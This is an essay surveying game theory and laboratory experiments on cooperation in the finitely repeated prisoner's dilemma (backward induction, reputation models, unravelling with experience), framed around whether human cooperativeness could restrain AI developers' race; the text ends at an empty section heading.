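# Human cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and its limits as a restraint on the AI race

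## The prisoner's dilemma and what game theory predicts

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom chooses either to cooperate or to defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, therefore predicts that self-interested players will defect. It predicts that they will defect in every round even if the same two players meet repeatedly, as long as they know which round is the last.

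People mostly don't play like that. In experiments on this game and its close relatives, they cooperate about half the time. This gives hope to some people who worry about the race among firms and states to build ever more capable AI. In their view, each developer would gain by pushing ahead while the others hold back, but all would be safer if all held back. They hope ordinary human cooperativeness might lead developers to hold back without anyone enforcing it. Whether the experiments support that hope depends on why people cooperate and what makes them stop, which are both hard to judge without knowing exactly what the theory predicts and assumes.

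### One round

Four payoffs define the game. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the standard names for them. The temptation T goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates. Two cooperators each get the reward R, two defectors each get the punishment P, and a player who cooperates while the other defects gets the sucker payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 1 meet that condition:

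| | Player B cooperates | Player B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player A cooperates** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| **Player A defects** | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by cooperating and 7 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Defecting earns A 2 more points in either case, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 3 each, when both could have had 5 by cooperating.

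A cooperator gives up 2 points to give the other player 4. If both cooperate, each ends up 2 points better off than if neither does. But each player's 4 points depend entirely on the other's choice, so neither can secure them by cooperating.

Theorists usually add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which ensures that players get more from steady cooperation than from taking turns defecting. With these payoffs, two players who take turns defecting get 7 + 1 = 8 points each over two rounds, while two who always cooperate get 10 each. Embrey and colleagues also point to a condition, T + S > 2P, that most of the literature has overlooked. It ensures that even one-sided cooperation raises the total. These payoffs meet this condition, since the two players together get 6 points if neither cooperates, 8 if one does and 10 if both do.

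Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, traces the name "prisoner's dilemma" to Albert Tucker, who saw the game on a colleague's blackboard in 1950 and made up a story to go with it. In the story, two prisoners must each decide whether to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do.

Experimenters pay their subjects in all sorts of points and currencies, so comparing one experiment with another takes a common scale. Embrey and colleagues shift and stretch the payoffs until mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, which changes nothing about which choice is better. Two numbers then describe the whole game. The gain g is what a player adds, in one round, by defecting on a cooperator:

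g = (T − P)/(R − P) − 1

The loss l is what a player forgoes, in one round, by cooperating with a defector:

l = (P − S)/(R − P)

For the payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 1, g = 4/2 − 1 = 1 and l = 2/2 = 1. A larger g makes defection more tempting, and a larger l means a player loses more by cooperating with someone who defects.

### Ten rounds with a known end

Now the same two players play ten rounds with these payoffs, and both know there will be exactly ten. This is a repeated game (many papers call it a supergame), and its number of rounds is the horizon, H. Repetition seems likely to encourage cooperation, because a player who defects in round 3 can expect retaliation in round 4.

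Round 10 is the last, so neither player has any reason to protect the other's goodwill, and both defect as they would in a one-round game. A player might consider cooperating in round 9 to encourage the other to cooperate in round 10. But both already know that round 10 will bring defection whatever happens in round 9, so they defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Each player ends up with 30 points, when both could have earned 50. Threats don't help, because the punishment for defecting in round 9 would be defection in round 10, which will happen anyway.

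In a repeated game, a strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do after anything the partner might have done. A player using always defect defects in every round. A player using grim trigger cooperates until the partner first defects, then defects for the rest of the game. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in round 1 and then copies the partner's previous move. Players using either of these last two strategies are conditional cooperators because they cooperate as long as the partner does. A player using a threshold strategy cooperates conditionally up to a chosen round and defects from then on, even if the partner has always cooperated.

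The table gives a player's own total over ten rounds when these plans play each other. Tit-for-tat would score the same as grim trigger in every pairing shown.

| Own strategy | Against always defect | Against grim trigger | Against a partner who defects from round 10 | Against a partner who defects from round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 30 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Grim trigger | 28 | 50 | 46 | 44 |
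| Defect from round 10 | 28 | 52 | 48 | 44 |
| Defect from round 9 | 28 | 50 | 50 | 46 |

The best reply to grim trigger is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, for 52 points. The best reply to somebody who does that is to defect from round 9, for 50, and the best reply to that is to defect from round 8, for 48. A player always scores 2 points more by defecting one round before the partner than by matching them. This chain of replies ends at always defect, the only strategy in the table that is a best reply to itself. A pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both players defect throughout in every such equilibrium.

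The table also shows that this conclusion is much weaker than the one-round result. Defecting is the best choice against any partner in a single round, but as Roth notes, always defecting no longer dominates over ten. Against a grim-trigger partner, always defecting earns 34 points, while cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 52. A player who opens with cooperation against a committed defector loses only 2 points. The best plan therefore depends on what sort of partner a player has, and the backward-induction result depends on assuming that both players already know this.

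The argument for defecting in every round assumes that the players know a lot about each other. To defect in round 10, a player needs only to be rational and selfish. To be sure that defecting is right in round 9, the player must also be sure that the partner is rational and selfish, and so will defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9. In round 8 each must also be sure that the other is sure of this, and by round 1 the chain is nine links long. Game theorists say the players' rationality and selfishness must be common knowledge, meaning that both are rational and selfish, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Any real doubt along the chain can break the argument, because a player who thinks the partner might reciprocate has a reason to cooperate for a while.

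In this argument, a "selfish" player is one who cares only about their own points. Suppose instead that a player values each of their partner's points at 0.6 of their own. Cooperating takes 2 points from the player and gives the partner 4, which the player values at 2.4, so cooperating is the better choice even in a single round. This choice is not a mistake about the game, because the payoffs on the experimenter's sheet leave out the value the player places on the partner's points.

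The other assumption is that the players know which round is last. If they don't, the backward induction cannot start, and theory permits cooperation.

### The experiment of 1950

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher were the first to test this prediction against real behaviour, in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Their experiment had only two players, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, who played 100 rounds against each other and could communicate only through their moves.

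The payoffs were in pennies and differed between the players. Each round of mutual cooperation paid the first player half a penny and the second one penny. Mutual defection paid the first nothing and the second half a penny. If the first player defected on a cooperator, he gained one penny and the second lost one. If the second defected on a cooperator, he gained two pennies and the first lost one. On the common scale, the first player faced g = 1 and l = 2 and the second g = 2 and l = 3, so the game was harsher for both than the one with payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 1. Flood and Dresher chose these payoffs deliberately. Roth writes that they expected a demanding test of the theory, because equilibrium play would be so much less profitable than cooperation.

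If both men had defected in all 100 rounds, the first would have earned nothing and the second 50 cents. If both had cooperated every time, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents.

Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that the first player cooperated in 68 rounds and the second in 78. Together with the earnings, those counts imply that both men cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14. The first player defected while the second cooperated in another 18, and the reverse happened in the remaining 8. The first player at first expected both to defect, while the second saw the value of cooperation early and started cooperating. After about ten rounds they mostly cooperated, but the first player kept defecting because he was unhappy that his partner earned more, and his partner would punish him in the next round. The men wrote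 comments as they played, and in his the second player called the first "the stinker" and "a shady character".

Both men cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. The first player, who had worried in his notes that his partner might defect first, defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100. So the two players understood the first step or two of backward induction but didn't carry it back very far.

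Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the theory that people choose equilibrium strategies, and thought a principle of splitting the difference would explain such games better. Nash disagreed, and they printed his objection in full. He argued that the session was a single trial of one very large game, in which each man could react to everything the other had done, rather than a hundred trials of a small game. Always defecting was still the only strict equilibrium of that game. But a pair of trigger strategies, in which each player cooperates until the other defects, was in Nash's words "very nearly at equilibrium".

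The payoffs support Nash's view of how near this play is to equilibrium. Against a partner who plays such a strategy, defecting in the last round would add only half a penny to the 50 cents the first player could earn from steady cooperation, and one penny to the second player's dollar. Nash also thought 100 rounds were too many for anybody to reason back through. He said one should expect play much like that in a game with no fixed end, plus "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". This fairly describes rounds 99 and 100, though Nash had already seen the results. He was surprised by how much money the two men had failed to earn, and wrote that "One would have thought them more rational".

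Nash also proposed a better test, in which players would change partners and not learn the others' choices until all the trials were over. This would remove the interaction between rounds, and he expected very different results. Flood and Dresher welcomed his comments but kept their own interpretation.

One pair of players cannot settle this argument, but Roth reports that later experimenters have many times found earnings far from the equilibrium prediction and well short of full cooperation, as Flood and Dresher did. Both sides of the 1950 exchange are still recognisable in the modern debate. Flood and Dresher thought the theory was wrong about what people are trying to do, while Nash thought people were pursuing their own interest in a long game, a bit clumsily.

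### How large the gap is

The broadest count of how often people cooperate comes from *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis that pools results from 511 studies from 1956 to 2017, with 63,342 participants. It found no decline in cooperation among Americans over those 61 years, and if anything a slight rise.

The *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* report a mean cooperation rate of 49% (95% confidence interval: 47% to 50%) across 635 estimates from samples of students and young adults, which make up nearly all of the data. Theory predicts a rate close to zero for rational and selfish players.

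The 49% average, however, pools prisoner's dilemmas with public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. Where players could give part of their money, "cooperation" means the share they gave. All the participants were in the United States. The narrow interval describes only the average. Individual results vary very widely around it, and about 96% of the variation among the estimates reflects real differences between samples rather than chance. Bohnet and Kübler, in a 2005 experiment, recorded 10% cooperation in one version of a single-round prisoner's dilemma, while Yuan and colleagues set aside seven samples as extreme outliers because their rates were 93% or more.

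Payoffs account for some of this. Yuan and colleagues measure them with the K index, (R − P)/(T − S), which compares what two players gain by cooperating together with the whole spread between the best and the worst payoff. K lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a milder conflict of interest. For the payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 1 it is 2/6, or about 0.33. The clearest demonstration among the studies in the supplement is a single-round prisoner's dilemma that Charness, Rigotti and colleagues published in 2016, with between 81 and 98 people in each version:

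| K index | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| 0.17 | 23% |
| 0.33 | 34% |
| 0.50 | 51% |
| 0.67 | 60% |

Defection is the dominant choice in all four versions, so game theory predicts that people will defect in each. But people responded strongly to a difference that should not matter under the theory.

The same pattern is much weaker across the whole collection of studies. The regression on all 660 estimates, which adjusts for other features of the studies, implies that moving K from 0.17 to 0.67 raises cooperation by only about five percentage points, compared with 37 in the experiment by Charness and colleagues. Among the student and young-adult samples alone, the data are compatible with no effect. The studies probably differ in so many other ways that the effect of the payoffs is hard to detect. For instance, Acevedo and Krueger ran two studies in 2003 with the same K of 0.50, and found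 61% cooperation in one and 23% in the other.

People cooperate about half the time on average, but that average is a poor guide to any particular game. A rate of 49% could come from a population in which about half the people always cooperate and the rest never do, or from one in which everybody cooperates for the first half of the game and then stops. The rate also doesn't show why people cooperate. Players may care about their partner, fear retaliation in the next round or not yet have worked out that defecting would earn them more, and the recorded move is the same in each case. Fear of retaliation can't explain all cooperation, since people also cooperate in single-round games. These motives would lead to very different behaviour in an AI race. A developer that holds back only for fear of what rivals will do next has no reason to keep holding back once it expects the next move to decide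 the race.

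## The view that cooperation is self-interested

A selfish player who might be facing a conditional cooperator has a good reason to cooperate, even if both players know which round is last. On this view, people cooperate in experiments because they expect to earn more that way, whether or not they are kind.

This calculation uses the ten-round game with payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 1, and assumes for now that every partner is either a conditional cooperator or a constant defector. A player who cooperates until the partner defects or the tenth round begins, and defects from then on, earns 52 points against a conditional cooperator and 28 against a constant defector. Always defecting earns 34 and 30. Cooperating therefore earns 18 points more with the first kind of partner and 2 points fewer with the second. If p is the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator, cooperating has the higher expected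 score when 18p > 2(1 − p), or when p is above one in ten.

The number of rounds matters a lot here. The player gains R − P in every round but one, and risks losing P − S only once, so the break-even chance is

(P − S)/((P − S) + (H − 1)(R − P))

With these payoffs, a selfish player would cooperate in a game of 100 rounds if they saw at least a one in a hundred chance that the other player would reciprocate, but in a game of two rounds the chance would have to be at least one in two. If an AI race had these payoffs and only two moves left, a selfish developer would hold back only if it saw at least a one in two chance that its rival would reciprocate.

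This example leaves out that selfish partners can make the same calculation, which seems to restart the chain of replies that leads back to defection in round 1.

### The model of 1982

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, worked out what happens when everybody reasons this way. In their main model, player A thinks there is a small chance that player B can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise B is selfish and free to choose any plan. They look for a sequential equilibrium, in which each player's plan is best from every point onwards, given beliefs that the player updates as the partner moves.

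Tit-for-tat never defects on a partner who has just cooperated, so if B does, A knows for certain that B is selfish. By backward induction, both then defect until the end. B would gain at most 4 points over mutual defection in that one round and would lose all the cooperation that might have followed.

A can always cooperate until B defects and then defect for good. If n rounds remain and A puts the chance that B plays tit-for-tat at q, this plan earns A on average at least 2qn − 2 points more than mutual defection would. B can share in these earnings by playing tit-for-tat, because a player who copies the partner's last move never ends up more than 6 points behind. When enough rounds remain, B's share is worth more than the 4 points from defecting, so a selfish B behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player. A then has little to gain by defecting, because B will retaliate at once.

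Kreps and colleagues prove that there is a limit to the number of rounds in which either player defects. The limit depends on the payoffs and on A's initial doubt, but not on the length of the game, so extra rounds only add cooperation. In the equilibria that are best for the players, they defect only near the end.

The proof guarantees very little in a short game. With payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 1 and a 10% chance that the other player uses tit-for-tat, it rules out defection only while more than 83 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose, and give an example in which players should defect only in the last round.

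Cooperation is possible even if A has no doubt that B is selfish. Suppose A knows that B is selfish, but B isn't sure that A knows. B will imitate tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling A, and A will pretend to be fooled because A does better that way. The same thing happens if B knows that A knows, but A isn't sure that B does, and so on. Two selfish players who each know the other is selfish can cooperate until near the end of the game, as long as their selfishness is not common knowledge. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* reports in its abstract that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to allow cooperation.

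Tit-for-tat is a rather mechanical strategy, so Kreps and colleagues also tried the more natural assumption that some people enjoy cooperating with a partner who cooperates. The result is weaker, and it requires each player to be unsure whether the other is such a person. Cooperation until the last few rounds is one equilibrium, but there is also one with no lasting cooperation, because even people who enjoy mutual cooperation have no reason to cooperate if they expect their partner to defect.

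### The same model over ten rounds

In *Cooperation without Reputation* (1996), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues set out the equations for a game in which each player has the same small doubt that the other is selfish. With payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 1, a selfish player who cooperates in round 9 loses 2 points whatever the partner does. That cooperation gains the player 4 points in round 10 only if the partner is a genuine conditional cooperator, since a selfish partner will defect in round 10 anyway. So a selfish player cooperates in round 9 only if the chance that the partner is genuine has reached one half. The general formula for this threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

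A belief that starts at 10% can reach 50% only if some selfish players drop out along the way. They do this by defecting at random, at a rate that leaves a selfish partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Each round of mutual cooperation then makes it more likely that the partner is genuine. Solving the equations for these payoffs gives the following path for as long as both players have always cooperated:

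| Round | Chance that the partner is genuine | Chance that the partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 80% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 20% | 80% |
| 7 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 8 | 40% | 80% |
| 9 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% |

Cooperation can start from a much lower initial belief here than in the simple example, because selfish partners also cooperate for a while and so there is more to gain. By the same equations, an initial belief of one in 32 is enough for some selfish players to cooperate in round 1, compared with one in ten before. But cooperation also breaks down much sooner. In the path above, about four in five pairs of selfish players have stopped cooperating by the end of round 5, while in the simple example they cooperate until round 9.

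### Changing what players can expect from a partner

If this theory is right, people should cooperate more when they can build a reputation, and more still when they have better grounds for thinking that their partner will reciprocate. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied both. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the four versions of the experiment, in each of which people made 200 choices:

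| Version | What people played | Chance of facing a tit-for-tat computer |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 200 single rounds | None |
| Partners | 20 games of ten rounds | None |
| Computer0 | 20 games of ten rounds | 0.1% |
| Computer50 | 20 games of ten rounds | 50% |

People cooperated most in Computer50 and least in Strangers. Partners and Computer0 were in between, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. By the end of the session, more than 60% of people in each of the three repeated versions cooperated in round 1. Cooperation in these versions stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and fell below 10% in the last round. In Strangers, it was below 30% in the last ten rounds.

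The gap in cooperation between strangers and partners is good evidence that people cooperate partly for the sake of later rounds. The effect of the computer is more ambiguous evidence. A selfish player has more reason to cooperate if the partner is probably a tit-for-tat program, but so does an unselfish player who wants to cooperate with those who cooperate back.

Players in Computer0 knew that they would almost never meet the program, yet they cooperated about as much as Partners. If they expected their partner to reciprocate, that expectation must have come mostly from what they already believed about other people. Andreoni and Miller call the tendency to cooperate that people bring to the experiment "homemade altruism", and suggest that players' beliefs about how common it is may be about right.

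### Following individual pairs

Cooper and colleagues also compared single with repeated play, and checked individual pairs as well as averages against the theory. The payoffs were 1,000, 800, 350 and 0 points, and each point added a tenth of a percentage point to the player's chance of winning a dollar. Forty people played 20 single games, each with a different partner, in an order that ensured no move could affect how later partners behaved. Another 30 people played ten single games for practice and then two ten-round games.

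In the single games, 38% of choices were cooperative in the first ten and 22% in the last ten. In the ten-round games the rates were 52% and 57%. So in the last ten, repetition more than doubled cooperation among people with similar experience, as the reputation theory predicts.

The players' choices fit the theory badly in detail. In the equilibrium, both players defect for the rest of the game once either has defected, and selfish players always defect in round 10. Only 3 of the 30 pairs behaved like that. The theory also predicted that cooperation would start at almost 70% and fall below 10% by round 5, but it stayed above 50% through round 9. In round 10, when a reputation could no longer help a player, 14 of 60 choices were still cooperative.

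Altruism alone doesn't explain the results either. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the single games that 12.5% of people were altruists. Without reputation building, more than 70% would have to be altruists to produce the cooperation seen in the ten-round games, and that still wouldn't explain why cooperation dropped at the end. A mixture of altruists and reputation builders fits about 30% of the pairs.

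These results are strong evidence against one particular equilibrium but weaker evidence against the general idea. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that such models have many equilibria, depending on which kinds of unusual partner players imagine. For example, a tit-for-tat player forgives, so someone who believes such partners exist may well cooperate again after a defection. This flexibility makes the theory harder to refute, but it also makes its predictions much less precise.

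### Asking people what they would do in the last round

A more direct way to separate the motives is to test whether people who cooperate would stop if they knew no more rounds would follow. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2012) did this with 180 people in the Netherlands. Each pair played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first and the other replied, and after every round there was a 60% chance of another. In the main version, with 30 pairs, players chose what to do if the round was the last and what to do if it wasn't. Second movers also chose a reply to each possible move by the first mover.

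This takes the guesswork out of interpreting the second movers' behaviour. They could promise to cooperate in the last round only if the first mover did, so they had no need to defect out of fear. Their instructions fell into these groups:

| What the second mover chose | Share |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% |
| Reciprocate, but defect in the last round | 33% |
| Reciprocate, including in the last round | 6% |
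| Always cooperate | 5% |
| Something else | 13% |

Among second movers, 57% of cooperation came from people who reciprocated only while the game continued. First movers seem to have understood this, since their most common plan, used by 42%, was to cooperate unless the round was the last. Reuben and Suetens attribute more than half of the fall in cooperation in last rounds to first movers who expected the second mover to defect.

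This is probably the best evidence for the self-interested view, though it comes from only 30 people who moved second. The game was also close to one in which players who know each other to be selfish can sustain cooperation. With these payoffs, that would have required a 61% chance of another round, and the actual chance was 60%. Reuben and Suetens calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, a selfish second mover would gain from building a reputation if at least 2.8% of first movers were genuine reciprocators. Against the actual first movers, reputation building earned 48.0 points on average, compared with 48.1 for always defecting, so the strategic cooperators gained nothing from it.

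Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, reached a similar conclusion with a different game. In each round, a computer drew one payoff for each of two players. The payoffs always added up to zero or more, but one could be negative. Neither player got anything unless both accepted, so accepting a negative payoff was a favour to the partner. Each game lasted at least six rounds, and from the sixth round on, there was an 80% chance of another round.

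According to the 2011 working-paper version of the study, 28 of the 132 students changed partners after every game and were told when the last round had come. They accepted 11.2% of costly offers in that round and 19.4% in earlier ones. Acceptance didn't fall in this way when students kept the same partner from game to game, presumably because the last round of one game wasn't the end of the relationship. Cabral and colleagues also classed 74.2% of the students as strictly selfish, 19.2% as having some concern for others and 3.7% as responding to past kindness.

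The 74.2% may be too high, because it counts students whose decisions showed no statistically detectable response to what the partner stood to gain, and such a test could easily miss weak concern for the partner. The published abstract is also worded more cautiously about kindness, and mentions "a more subtle way in which past kindness affects behavior". In the working paper, students whose partners had been kinder in the first five games tended to accept larger losses in the last five. The experiment is evidence about people's motives but doesn't test the 1982 model, because selfish players can sustain favours in a game with no fixed end.

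### Cooperation where no reputation can form

One objection to this view is that people also cooperate in single games with strangers, where no reputation can form. Andreoni and Miller found that cooperation among strangers did not fade over 200 single rounds. In the later single games run by Cooper and colleagues, 22% of choices were cooperative.

A defender of the self-interested view can accept this, because the model depends on people believing that some partners are genuine cooperators, and that belief is easier to explain if it is true. Andreoni and Miller concluded that players' reputations were "well-deserved". Cooper and colleagues estimated that 12.5% of people were altruists, which is above the break-even chance of about 8% that their payoffs give in the simple example. A selfish person in that experiment therefore had good reason to cooperate for most of a ten-round game. Guttman's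 *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* uses an evolutionary model to explain where the tit-for-tat players come from, rather than assuming them.

I.e. a minority cooperates for its own reasons and a larger number imitates it for gain.

 That is a coherent position, but it makes the self-interested view an account of most cooperation rather than all of it.

Two later experiments raise the harder problem of whether the imitators are really calculating. Embrey and colleagues describe one by Cox and others from 2015, in which one player moved first in each round and the other replied. The experimenters showed first movers how their partner had behaved in an earlier repeated game. This should have removed much of the doubt on which reputation building depends, but people cooperated more. Cox and his colleagues suggest that players guess naively at the partner's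 strategy, choose a round in which to stop cooperating, and don't consider that the partner may be doing the same. This reasoning is much closer to the simple example with its one-in-ten threshold than to the full equilibrium.

The other experiment, Reuben and Suetens's *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, used repeated games in which reciprocating only while the game continues is a mistake for anyone who wants to earn the most, whatever they believe about their partner. Reciprocating in this way was still one of the most common cooperative strategies. So people who stop cooperating in the last round may be following a habit that usually benefits them outside the laboratory, and their behaviour in the 2012 experiment doesn't prove that they had worked out how to earn the most there.

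### Players who settle for nearly the most

Two other theories also assume that players are self-interested, but make weaker assumptions about how they play. The first is Roy Radner's 1986 theory of epsilon-equilibria, in which, as Embrey and colleagues put it, players "are content to get close to the maximum". If both players use grim trigger in the ten-round game, each earns 50 points, and neither could earn more than 52 by changing plan. A player who doesn't mind missing 0.2 points a round has no reason to change. Over 100 rounds the most a player could gain is still 2 points, or 0.02 a round, so the temptation becomes trivial as the game gets longer. Nash made the same point about the 1950 experiment.

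Radner's idea explains why cooperation can last even when players have no doubts about their partners, but not why people who would settle for 50 points so often defect at the end to get 52. Friedman and Oprea used the idea in 2012 to explain why people cooperated much more when they could change their move at any moment than when they played eight separate rounds. A player who can react almost at once loses very little by waiting for the other to defect first.

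Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, limits the players in a different way. Each player must choose one probability of following grim trigger and use it in every round, so nobody can plan to cooperate for nine rounds and defect only in the tenth. Under this restriction, full cooperation is stable if and only if

(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R)

A player who becomes slightly less likely to follow grim trigger is about equally likely to defect first in any round. The player gains T − R once, and then an average of (H − 1)/2 rounds of punishment follow, each lowering the player's payoff by R − P. Full cooperation is therefore stable when (H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R). With T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 1, this becomes 2(H − 1) ≥ 4, which holds in any game of three rounds or more. In the ten-round game, the left side is 18 and the right side is 4.

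The result depends entirely on the restriction, and people in experiments don't follow it. Under Seven's condition, players would cooperate as readily in the last round as in the first, but fewer than 10% of Andreoni and Miller's players cooperated by the end of their repeated games. In Reuben and Suetens's 2012 experiment, a third of the second movers gave instructions to reciprocate until the last round and then defect, a plan that the theory rules out.

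## The view that cooperation unravels with experience

When people play the same repeated game many times with changing partners, most of them need several games to learn to cooperate steadily, and after that they learn to defect near the end of each game. This suggests that they don't cooperate because they have worked out that it pays, since they would then do it as well in their first game as in their twentieth. Some economists suspect that steady cooperation is only a stage in this learning. As players gain experience, the first defection moves to earlier rounds, which economists call unravelling, and with enough experience it might reach round 1. If so, the cooperation rate in an experiment depends a lot on how many games the participants played.

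### Two experiments that seem to disagree

The classic evidence comes from *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986). Thirty-five first-year economics and business students in Bielefeld, Germany, each played 25 games of ten rounds. Mutual cooperation paid each player 60 pfennigs a round, and mutual defection paid 10. A player who defected on a cooperator got 145, and the cooperator lost 50. On the common scale, g = 1.7 and l = 1.2. The students sat in separate rooms and gave their decisions over an intercom. They also wrote down their reasons and said what they expected their partner to do.

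Most games followed a regular pattern only after players had gained experience. In this pattern, both players cooperated for at least four rounds, and after either first defected, both defected until the end. Embrey and colleagues report that 18% of the first five games followed it, compared with 96% of the last five. Selten and Stoecker see this as a problem for the reputation model of 1982, which predicts the pattern even for beginners. They also doubt that people cooperate because they value cooperation for its own sake, since those who defect at the end evidently care more about the money.

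Once the students had learned the pattern, they planned to defect earlier and earlier. On average, they planned to defect first in round 9.2 in the thirteenth game and in round 7.4 in the twenty-fifth. The students played in six separate groups, and the trend appeared in all of them, though at very different speeds. By the last game, the average was round 5.5 in one group and still round 9.0 in another.

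These averages involve some guesswork. If one player defects first, nobody can see when the other would have defected. This happened in 198 of 621 cases. Selten and Stoecker settled 84 of them from the students' written reasons and estimated the other 114. Embrey and colleagues add that the averages cover a slightly different set of players in each game, which could produce a false trend. This is unlikely to explain much of the trend, because the averages include at least 16 of the 18 pairs in each game from the thirteenth on.

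Selten and Stoecker propose a simple learning rule to explain the trend. A player who planned to defect from round 9 may plan on round 8 next time if the partner defected earlier. The player may do the same if both defected in round 9, though the reason is weaker. If the player defected first, the partner might have cooperated for longer, so the player may try round 10 next time. Only 21 of 585 reactions went in a direction that the rule excludes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule always allows a player to change nothing. A better test fitted the rule to each student's first 20 games and predicted which students would change their planned round most in the last five. The predicted and actual rankings were positively correlated in all five groups tested, significantly in three.

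In a small group, this rule must eventually lead to defection in every round. The player who plans to hold out longest never defects before a partner does, so never has a reason to hold out longer. The latest planned defection in the group therefore cannot move later, but it can always move earlier. In a very large population, the outcome is much less certain. Suppose players plan to defect one round earlier 10% of the time after both defect in the same round, and one round later 50% of the time after defecting first. If they move one round earlier 35.5% of the time after the partner defects first, nearly all first defections stay in the last three rounds, but if that figure is 35.6%, nearly all end up in the first three.

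Selten and Stoecker also warn that even the small-group result might not hold if there were slight errors in the rule, and they leave open whether cooperation would disappear. Three of their students never planned to defect and wrote that this was a matter of principle.

Andreoni and Miller seemed to find the opposite. In their Partners version, the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 in the first game to 5.5 in the last. Payoffs and game length can hardly explain the disagreement, since the payoffs were almost the same on the common scale (g = 1.67 and l = 1.33) and the number of rounds was identical. A more likely explanation is that Selten and Stoecker's averages start at the thirteenth game, when nearly everybody had learned to cooperate, while Andreoni and Miller's start at the first.

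### How learning hides unravelling

Embrey and colleagues (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2018) reanalyzed the raw data from five earlier experiments with 340 people, including Andreoni and Miller's. The table shows some of the results, with the figure for the first game before the arrow and the last game after it.

| Rounds | g | l | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in last round | Average round of first defection |
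|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 18% → 14% | 10% → 11% | 1.2 → 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 44% → 32% | 25% → 8% | 2.0 → 1.6 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 43% → 67% | 23% → 3% | 2.3 → 3.5 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% → 87% | 30% → 23% | 3.1 → 6.1 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 61% → 93% | 22% → 7% | 3.2 → 7.4 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 36% → 86% | 14% → 0% | 1.5 → 5.5 |

In the longer games, people learned to cooperate more at the start and less at the end, and the average round of first defection combines these two changes. Embrey and colleagues explain the changes by how people learn to use threshold strategies. Beginners often switch between cooperating and defecting. With practice they stick to a threshold, so they no longer defect early by accident or as an experiment.

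A made-up example shows how much this can distort the average. A player plans to defect from round 8 but has a one in five chance of defecting by mistake in each earlier round. Against a partner who never defects first, this player's first defection comes on average just after round 4. With experience, the player stops making these mistakes and also decides to defect one round sooner, from round 7. The average first defection has then moved from about round 4 to round 7, so the player seems to have learned to cooperate even though the plan has become less cooperative.

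In the five earlier experiments, the share of play that fitted some threshold strategy rose from 52% in the first game to 79% in the last. This measure is rather broad, because it counts always defecting as a threshold strategy in which defection starts in round 1, so people who give up on cooperation add to the total. But giving up can't explain the rise in the longer games, where more people cooperated in round 1 at the end of the experiments than at the beginning.

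One of the five experiments, by Bereby-Meyer and Roth in 2006, also gives some direct evidence that people learn from results. In one version, the experimenters made the payoffs partly random without changing their averages, so players got less reliable feedback on each choice. Players in that version made less progress toward both cooperating early and defecting late.

Once players use threshold strategies, each gains g on the common scale by starting to defect one round before the partner, as in the ten-round example. Each additional round of earlier defection gives up a round of mutual cooperation and lowers the player's payoff by 1. A player who starts defecting one round after the partner loses l.

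But players don't know their partner's threshold. Some discover that most partners hold out longer than they do, so it makes sense for them to defect later. Unravelling can therefore be slow even when everybody is trying to earn as much as possible.

### How much trust it takes to start cooperating

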